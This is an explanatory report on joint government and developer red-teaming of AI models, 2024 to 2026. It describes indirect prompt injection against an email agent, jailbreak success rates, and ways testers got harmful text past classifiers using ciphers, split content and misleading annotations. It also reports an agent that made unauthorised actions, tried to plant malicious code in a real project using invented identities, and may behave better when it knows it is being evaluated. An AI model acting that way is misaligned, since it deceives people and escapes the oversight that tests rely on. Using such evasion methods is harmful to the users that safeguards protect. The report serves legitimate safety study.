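# How governments and AI developers design adversarial testing standards together

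## What adversarial testing is and what a standard for it must settle

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the attempt to make an AI system break its rules, reveal a weakness or help someone do harm. Testers act as attackers so that the developer learns of a flaw before a real attacker uses it. Since 2024, government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom have tested leading models with their developers under voluntary agreements. The institutes and developers are writing much of the method as they test.

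Official definitions of AI red-teaming differ. In its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as an organised search for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often carried out under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls it third-party evaluation and a subset of the wider work of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. A developer whose own staff attack its model before release would therefore meet NIST's definition but not CISA's. This difference matters when a law or contract requires a company to "red-team" something. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned regulators that such a requirement is wide open to interpretation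 without a common definition.

### One email agent, four kinds of test

A language model connected to someone's mailbox might have permission to answer and forward messages and add calendar appointments. Engineers could test such an agent in at least four ways.

In ordinary quality testing, testers check whether an AI system does its job for a user who means well. For example, they check whether it schedules an appointment for the right day, or whether its summary of a long thread leaves out the one message with the deadline.

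A fixed benchmark is a stored set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The engineers might give the agent 500 saved messages to sort, then give the same 500 to a competitor's agent. Because the messages never change, the scores are comparable, but a model trained on those messages can score higher than it would on new ones.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are meant to stop misuse, and include trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring. For the email agent, testers might ask whether the underlying model can write a fraudulent message good enough to make a payroll clerk change a bank account number. They don't need to trick the agent, because they want to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

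In an adversarial test, for example, a tester might send an AI agent an email whose quoted text contains an instruction to forward every message from the bank to an outside address. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's command arrives inside material that the agent is processing for its user. If the agent ignores the instruction, the tester rewords it, disguises it as a note from the IT department, and tries again. Adversarial testing differs from a stored set of questions because the tester adapts to the agent's behaviour.

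Adversarial testing overlaps with benchmarking and capability evaluation. Testers can reuse a fixed set of past successful attacks as a benchmark, which makes products comparable but means the attacks no longer adapt to the system being tested. Capability evaluators who get past a model's refusals to measure the skill behind them are also testing its safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and which methods they used to get round them. However, it does not cover red-team testing or most testing of agents.

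NIST tried combining three kinds of testing in a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red teaming probes malicious use, and field testing follows human users in realistic settings. NIST (2025) reported that the pilot had combined data from all three in a single measurement scheme. The combination makes sense because an adversarial test can prove that a system has a hole but not that it has none. If testers try for a month to steal the bank messages from the email agent and fail, they have shown only that they could not find a way with that much effort.

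### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using red teams to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. NIST's glossary defines a red team in this older sense as a group authorized to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, in order to show the defenders what damage an attack would do and what works against it.

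AI developers borrowed the term, and it reached a wider public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models by typing prompts. Among other things, they tried to get a model to give a confident wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET reports that some experts think this resembles stress-testing software more than breaking into a network.

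Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, including whether to go ahead with it at all, and that AI companies have reduced it to finding flaws in models they have already built. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower criticism that is more directly relevant to standards. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about its computer-security counterpart. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and the system's owner agree on scope and rules, and none of the computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because researchers may leave out such details, but omissions alone are unlikely to explain so complete a gap.

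Sinha and colleagues want AI testing and computer-security testing to merge, with AI testers adopting the written rules of engagement that security teams already use. They also report the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software, and that a borrowed structure could stifle a fast-changing field. Their paper gives some support to this objection. Programmers can often fix an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A red team testing a conventional mail server can list the bugs it finds and later check that each has been fixed. For the email agent, an accurate report is more likely to give the rate at which attacks succeed, which means little unless readers know how the testers produced it.

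### What a testing standard must settle

A testing standard is an agreed document that specifies how to run, score and report a test, so that different testers get comparable results. Suppose two teams attack the email agent and each publishes an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The table shows seven choices these hypothetical teams might have made.

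| What the standard must fix | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| The threat assumed | A stranger who can only send email | A colleague who knows how the agent works |
| The version tested | The product on sale, filters on | A copy from before release, filters off |
| The access given | The mailbox, as any user sees it | The agent's hidden instructions and its logs |
| The attack budget | One attempt per case, over two days | Fifty attempts per case, over six weeks |
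| The scoring rule | Success when a message leaves the mailbox | Success when the agent drafts the forwarding message |
| The reporting format | A single percentage | Every attempt, with settings and transcripts |
| Who acts on the result | The developer, if it wishes | The developer must repair the flaw, and Team B retests |

The attack budget covers testers' time, number of attempts, expertise, computing power and access, and the number of attempts alone can outweigh everything else. If each attempt on the email agent has an independent 2% chance of success, and the teams agree on every other row, Team A will report about 2%. Team B counts a case as broken if any of its fifty attempts works, so it will report about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because testers learn from their failures and some attacks will never work however often they are repeated, so the true gap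 could be wider or narrower. Still, nobody could tell from the two percentages that the teams had tested the same agent.

A version number alone does not fully identify the system being tested. The International Network notes that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and it wants evaluators to record the provider and all relevant settings as well. An agent's behavior also depends on the tools it can call, its permissions on the mailbox, and the filters around it. If the developer changes a filter the week after the test, the result describes a configuration that is no longer in use.

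When tests are run at scale, another language model often scores the results, and the International Network asks evaluators to check such scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network also advises, in guidance written for capability tests, that scoring criteria should be the same for every model under comparison, while prompts may vary if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. This distinction also suits adversarial testing, because attackers fit their attacks to the target. A standard that prescribed the exact wording of each malicious email would make results easy to compare but miss the attacks most likely to work on a particular product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) caution in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that even with all this fixed, the rate may not reproduce from one session to the next.

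Deciding how much a test report should include is difficult because another team needs full transcripts to repeat the test, but attackers can follow the transcript of a successful attack. Computer security researchers handle this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and publishes after an agreed delay. The delay works less well when nobody knows how to repair the flaw.

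The last row, who acts on the result, is the easiest to leave out. Majumdar and colleagues hold that red teaming becomes a performance unless somebody tracks the findings, makes the necessary repairs and checks that they caused no new problems. In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, the newsletter tairc recommends that the rules specify which decision the exercise will inform and when testers must stop. A stopping rule seems prudent when the system being tested can send real email.

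### Guidelines, formal standards, protocols and thresholds

People use the word "standard" loosely for several kinds of document. In a guideline, an agency or a group of experts recommends good practice, and nobody has to follow it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guideline and invited public comments until 31 March 2026. Members of a recognised standards body write a formal standard, working through drafts and comments until they reach consensus. It too is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, registered a joint project on AI red teaming in April 2025. Its scope runs from definitions and attack methods to the documentation of findings.

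A test protocol is more concrete. It is the full set of procedures for one evaluation, including how testers word the prompts and score the outputs. A threshold is the result at which a test triggers a consequence, such as a delayed release or a stronger safeguard. For the email agent, a guideline might recommend that testers report the number of attempts, and a formal standard might define what counts as one attempt. The protocol would set the number of attempts at fifty, and the threshold might be a 5% failure rate, above which the agent does not ship.

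The threshold is a decision about how much risk is acceptable, so a measurement method cannot determine it. The International Network excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance. Two governments could therefore adopt the same protocol, get the same number for the same agent, and disagree about whether it should go on sale.

### Who brings what to a joint test

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and has long written measurement methods and security guidance for industry. Its centre for testing advanced models was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks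 such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and developing methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models for the British government and publishes methods that others use, including a protocol for drawing out a model's full capabilities. Like CAISI, it has no general power to demand a model from a company.

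ISO and IEC provide a slow procedure through which national delegations and industry experts can agree on a text that no single government or company controls. The two organizations do no testing themselves.

Because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind control their models, only they can switch off a safeguard for a test, open the internal logs, or retrain the system afterwards. They also employ most of the people able to run expert red teaming at scale, according to Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.

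Outside testing firms and nonprofits are skilled at attacking models, have no stake in the product, and can sometimes provide far more testers. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public exercises, enrolled 457 US residents in a test alongside NIST's ARIA pilot in autumn 2024. They attacked three language models, including one set up as a meal planner, which they tried to make give harmful advice about food.

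The parties work together because each has something the others lack. A developer can attack its own email agent extensively without learning which techniques a foreign intelligence service uses, because that information is classified. The agencies that hold the information cannot apply it to a model they do not have. Outside testers may know how to attack such a system but lack both the classified information and the unreleased model. Each party would also be reluctant to accept a method that another wrote alone. But working together weakens independence, because a government institute that relies on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

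### What a voluntary agreement obliges a company to do

Most of this cooperation rests on documents with little legal force. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is a short, public example. It runs for 36 months and covers public services and scientific research as well as security. In the security section, Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", exchange technical information and take part in joint research.

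The general terms describe the whole document as voluntary and not legally binding. It creates no financial commitments, and participation neither helps nor harms the company's bids for government contracts. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* is also voluntary and non-binding. In the United States, NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary.

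A company that signs such a text makes a public promise that the government cannot enforce in court. If the company later withholds a model, it may embarrass itself and damage a useful relationship. Google DeepMind's memorandum sets no deadline for handing over a model and imposes no duty to delay a release or publish what the testers find. But it allows separate binding agreements, so a contract on confidentiality, for instance, could bind both sides to more than the memorandum does.

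The memorandum addresses only one of the seven choices in the table, access, and it does not define "priority technical access". The phrase could mean an early login to the finished product or a copy of the model with its refusals removed, which would allow very different tests. The testers and the company have to work out the rest themselves, and they had begun to do so well before the signing. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, published as the memorandum took effect, describes the previous two years of collaboration, which included testing frontier models.

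## Joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

### The memoranda of August 2024

The US government signed its first testing agreements with AI developers in August 2024. NIST announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The parties would also research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

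NIST's announcement summarised the memoranda without reproducing them. It mentioned no deadline for handing over a model, no test result that would delay a release and no duty to publish findings. It also left "access" undefined, as did the UK's later memorandum with Google DeepMind. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, and secrecy about terms has continued at the White House. By September 2026, it had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised that August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

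### Two joint reports from late 2024

The first joint US and UK report under these arrangements covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and then tested how well its safeguards held. Each institute ran its own tests but consulted the other on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published the report four weeks after it. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records the joint test alongside a separate assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

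The institutes had access to the model for a limited period. Staff first tried each evaluation on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might have lowered the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the results and wrote the report. The institutes warned that users with more time would probably get better performance from the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

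Much of NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* measures capability. For example, it reports that the model scored 32.5% on 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. UK AISI withheld its biology findings. The safeguards section covers the adversarial testing itself, and the institutes describe their method in detail.

Both institutes used jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. UK AISI had already built one against the previous version of Sonnet from a publicly known technique. It got the old version to comply with 98.7% of the requests UK AISI drew from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Without adjustment, it got the new version to comply with 77.8% of them on a single attempt and 97.8% within five. UK AISI also tried requests from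 a private set about criminal activity, written in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The jailbreak got the new version to comply with 71.8% of these on a single attempt and 85.3% within five.

The second pair of numbers shows that repeated attempts can be far from independent. If each of five attempts had an independent 71.8% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded on 99.8% of the requests (1 − 0.282⁵). The jailbreak failed all five times on about one request in seven, so repeating it helped much less on some requests than on others.

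UK AISI cautioned that the drop from 98.7% to 77.8% may only mean that the attack transferred imperfectly, not that Anthropic had strengthened its model, because an attack tuned on one model usually works best on that model. Two other public attacks gave opposite results, so someone who saw only one of them could have concluded that the update was safer, or that it was more dangerous. The success rate of one rose from 25.0% on the old version to 35.7% on the new one, on a single attempt. The success rate of the other, an attack the testers called exploratory, fell from 53% to 19% with up to twenty attempts allowed.

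UK AISI used a language model to judge whether each answer complied. To check these judgments, staff reviewed at least 80 randomly chosen "compliant" answers for most combinations of model, request set and attack. They agreed with the judgments more than 90% of the time in the worst case and more than 95% in the rest. UK AISI also tested whether the main jailbreak made the model less able, since a model that complies but gets the facts wrong is less dangerous than its compliance rate suggests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy was 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. A simple template attack on an agent built from the new model raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

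CAISI also ran UK AISI's main jailbreak on the same model, under a different name, along with three other attacks. It used HarmBench requests from the same three categories, but its automated grader scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, while UK AISI's judge gave a yes or a no. Without an attack, 98% of answers got the lowest score. Under each of the four attacks, at least half got a 4 or a 5. These results agree in substance with UK AISI's, but the two sets of scores can't be converted into each other. The institutes were close partners writing a single report, yet they had not settled on one scoring rule. Each rule captures something the other misses, since a binary score treats a vague answer and a detailed one alike, while a helpfulness scale depends on how the grader weighs detail.

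For OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered the same three capability areas but not safeguards, probably because the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. That version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, ran all the tests, fixed more bugs, and ran them all again. Cybersecurity specialists from CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

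On the 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best reference model. The institutes made no claim about other versions of o1 and said that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They also said their error bars did not reflect how much the results might change with a different agent design. This is a major limitation for comparing results between laboratories, since each tends to build its own agents.

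In both reports, the institutes said they were not judging whether the model was safe or fit for release, so no result could count as a pass or a fail. The procedure also ended when the staff wrote up their findings, with no step for the developer to repair the safeguards and the institutes to attack them again.

### Attack, report, repair, retest

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, each describing its work with both institutes. The institutes published much less. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both confirm that the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refer readers to the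 companies' posts for the rest. Most of what the public knows about these tests therefore comes from the companies whose products were being tested. They had good reason to describe the work favourably, although the institutes endorsed their accounts by linking to them.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the then-unreleased GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The parties did not tie the exercise to a single launch. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and built special configurations for them, which it later changed in response to their findings.

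The testers then looked for universal jailbreaks. These work across a range of forbidden requests, so an attacker does not need a new trick for each one. UK AISI's specialists in AI red teaming and biosecurity worked together to attack both individual answers from the model and the finished product with all its layers in place.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute's staff worked directly with the engineers responsible for a given problem. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained parts of its classifiers, the models that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content. By testing the product from end to end, UK AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, which a test of the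 model alone could not have revealed.

After each repair, UK AISI attacked the strengthened version, and this continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger as a result. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and while developing it they triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

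This evidence concerns an attacker's effort and risk of detection, which an attack success rate does not measure. A defence that eventually fails may still force an attacker to spend weeks on the attempt, or to act so conspicuously that the developer notices. But OpenAI did not publish the number of flags or the hours of work at the start and end of the exercise, so outsiders cannot tell how much either increased. It is also unclear how well the argument holds for an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

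In July 2025, CAISI instead tested the security of a product, ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team understand how the system fitted together, and the team attacked OpenAI's released version. It found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

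The flaws seemed harmless at first because other protections in the product blocked attempts to exploit them. OpenAI attributes this misjudgement to CAISI, while the security news site CyberScoop attributes it to OpenAI's own engineers. CAISI then combined the conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

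The 50% figure is the only success rate in either company's post, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. The exact rate matters less than usual for this kind of attack, because succeeding half the time is enough for an attacker who can target many users. The test also supports Sinha and colleagues' argument, based on their review of published papers, for merging AI testing with computer-security testing. A specialist in only one of these fields might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as unimportant, or reported a hijacking that the product's other defences would have contained. The attack combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking, which probably also sped up the repair, because a developer can block the whole attack by fixing its easiest step and leave the model's general susceptibility to hijacking for later. OpenAI doesn't describe retesting this fix.

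Anthropic's post is about Constitutional Classifiers, its system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of it on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and testing continued afterwards. Among other things, they found that misleading annotations could get harmful text past the early classifiers, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters, and Anthropic then improved its detection of encoded text. Another method was to break harmful content into pieces that looked harmless within a longer passage.

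The testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic decided that the weakness lay in the design, so it rebuilt the safeguard's architecture to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of training its system to spot that particular encoding. The testers also developed software that improves attacks automatically over many rounds, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on defences against the improved jailbreak when it published its account. The account contains no success rates and no count of the vulnerabilities.

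### Which access made the difference

Both companies attribute the results largely to how much they let the testers see. The table sets out what each of them describes providing.

| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI | What a tester gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased defences | Prototypes of its safeguards | Early versions of its classifiers | Flaws come to light while the design can still change |
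| Reduced safeguards | "Helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed, and single protections switched off | Models ranging from unprotected to fully protected | The tester can attack one layer at a time |
| Documents | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules | Less time goes on guesswork |
| Signals from the defence | The written reasoning of its monitoring models | Classifier scores for each attempt | A failed attempt still yields information |
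| Account enforcement | Bans switched off | No arrangement described | Testing continues after flags that would stop a normal user |

A helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, serves two purposes. Suppose a tester disguises a request for dangerous biological information and gets a useless reply. The disguise may have failed to get past the filter, or it may have got past the filter but made the model's answer worse. The tester can use the helpful-only model to see a full answer and judge how much of it the attack recovered. Anthropic also describes testers developing an attack against this model and then adding the defences back one by one.

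Classifier scores speed up the search. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the system blocked a message. A tester who can see the score might find that a change of wording lowers it from, hypothetically, 0.95 to 0.70. The system still blocks the message, but the tester knows the change helped and can continue in that direction. Software can use the scores in the same way to test thousands of variations. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar information by showing it the monitors' reasoning, which indicates why they flagged a message.

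Contact between the teams also mattered. Anthropic mentions daily communication during critical phases, and both companies argue that continuing work finds more complicated flaws than a single evaluation before launch. The contrast with 2024 gives this some support. In the Sonnet test, the institutes used mostly public attacks with little or no adaptation, and CAISI concluded that future evaluations might benefit from more time spent developing jailbreaks. A year later, they were tailoring attacks to one company's particular defences. But several things had changed by then, including the testers' experience and the defences. Neither company reports comparing testers with and without this access, so how much each item in the table contributed remains a matter of judgement.

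Deep access also changes what a result means. OpenAI points out that real attackers would lack the non-public tools and information and would face account bans, so UK AISI could find failures that a malicious user would be much less likely to reach. Testing with this access is a sensible way to find flaws before someone else does, but a poor way to estimate how often real attacks succeed. A standard would need to treat finding flaws and estimating success rates as separate tests, or at least require testers to list what they could see alongside every success rate.

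### A method, or a list of repairs

The collaborations fixed bugs. Their method is reusable only if an institute that was not involved could repeat the work with a third developer and get results that others could compare.

Much of the procedure would carry over to a new developer. Two competing companies, with different products and defences, arrived at nearly the same arrangement: early prototypes, models with reduced safeguards, internal documents, a signal from the defence, and frequent meetings. Some of the attacks found in testing can also be reused. UK AISI's jailbreak for the older Sonnet worked on its successor, and CAISI could run it with little or no modification. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring system, which OpenAI then used to measure later improvements. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it guards against the return of old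 faults. The automated attack system should be easier to transfer than an expert's instincts, if the new developer supplies a signal for it to follow.

Anthropic's rebuilt architecture is the best evidence that at least one repair fixed more than a single bug. A defence redesigned against a class of attacks should also stop untried variants. Confirming this would require new attacks from that class, preferably by testers who did not work on the original attacks. Anthropic publishes no results from such a test.

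The companies published hardly any measurements, so an institute starting from the two posts would not know how many attempts to make, when to stop, how to score a partial success or what result should worry it. Some of this may exist in private documents, and there are good reasons to withhold working attacks, but it should be possible to report the number of attempts and the scoring rule without helping an attacker. The institutes did so in 2024, when they published their success rates, the level of agreement between human and automated scoring, and the full prompt for CAISI's grader. Those attacks were fairly shallow, and less was published about the much more sophisticated attacks of 2025.

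Later evidence also raises doubts about how far the improvements spread. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. Investigators gave two platforms a scenario involving an explosive device and two a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid. All four resisted at first, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but investigators got past their safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

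GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The results still show that investigators using products on general sale could bypass some safeguards, a year after experts had attacked both companies' systems over many rounds. They do not show that the defences against biological misuse that UK AISI had worked on with OpenAI had weakened, because GAO tested different scenarios. On this evidence, the 2025 collaborations produced a good way for a government and a developer to work together, but not a testing standard. NIST's description of the institutes as "working towards best practices" in measurement and standards is more accurate than any stronger claim.

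### Government testing in 2026

By 2026 testers were giving agents more freedom, and the tests themselves had become risky. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests in which UK AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

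Reduced safeguards made testers more effective in 2025, but those testers looked mainly at what a model would write. An agent with internet access can also affect people who never agreed to take part in the test, so any standard for testing such agents has to cover containment as well as access and scoring.

Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with its next model, Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The candidate explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. If awareness accounts for much of the change, a model could pass a retest even though its developer had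 not fixed the fault.

The cycle of attack and repair also requires access to models before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. UK AISI had just done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ticong notes that an institute that receives a model after launch can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses them.

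The company may not have been solely responsible. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him on several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to retain access before release. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it could not legally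 require them to give it access.

The institute nevertheless continued to test OpenAI's models. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a study of whether models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate route for the attacker to find. UK AISI had spent five months building it and expected no model released that year to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and the median attempt took about 15 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

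These figures include the number of attempts, the time and the cost, which the companies' 2025 accounts mostly lacked. But they come from a capability evaluation in which UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it described the results as a minimum for what the models can do. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, OpenAI confirms that the institute tested a pre-release version and says the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The 12 successes therefore do not indicate how hard it would be to get the same help from the public version.

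## The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had agreements with five leading developers. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with UK AISI and described both agreements publicly.

### What NIST announced

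CAISI would evaluate models before and after their public release and carry out related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so it can thoroughly test abilities that matter for national security. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

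CAISI had already used several of these methods. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied models with reduced safeguards by 2025, and specialists from the National Security Agency had read transcripts in the 2024 test of o1. The stated purpose had changed more than the methods. In 2024, NIST wrote about evaluating risks and finding ways to reduce them. In 2026 it still mentioned voluntary product improvements, but it also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". These aims require different tests, because attacks adapted to one model's safeguards help improve them but can't be used to rank American models against Chinese ones, which requires giving every model identical tasks.

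NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme for AI. NIST published neither the old terms nor the new ones. It wants CAISI to test for dangerous capabilities, assess adversaries' AI systems, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. Judging by these tasks, the new terms probably tie testing more closely to national security, but they may not have changed the companies' promises about access.

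By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down the total, so it is unclear how many evaluations involved adversarial testing, or whether CAISI counted a retest after a fix as a second evaluation.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* described the companies as agreeing to hand over new models before deployment. NIST used softer wording, saying that the agreements "enable" evaluation before release, and mentioned no deadline for supplying a model. It did say that the parties had drafted the agreements to be flexible so that they could respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility is sensible, since a detailed procedure from 2024 would not have covered agents with internet access, but it also means that two tests under the same agreement,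 six months apart, may have little in common.

### Microsoft's promise to help write the method

Microsoft promises in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* to work with NIST on better methods for "adversarial assessments", which it describes as tests for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse a system, and failures. The partners will develop "more systematic and reproducible approaches", including shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing risks to safety, security and robustness.

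Microsoft promises more systematic and reproducible methods, which implies that current ones are not systematic or reproducible enough. The partners signed the agreement before they had these methods and expect to develop them under it. In the meantime, CAISI can test Microsoft's models with whatever procedure the two sides agree on each time.

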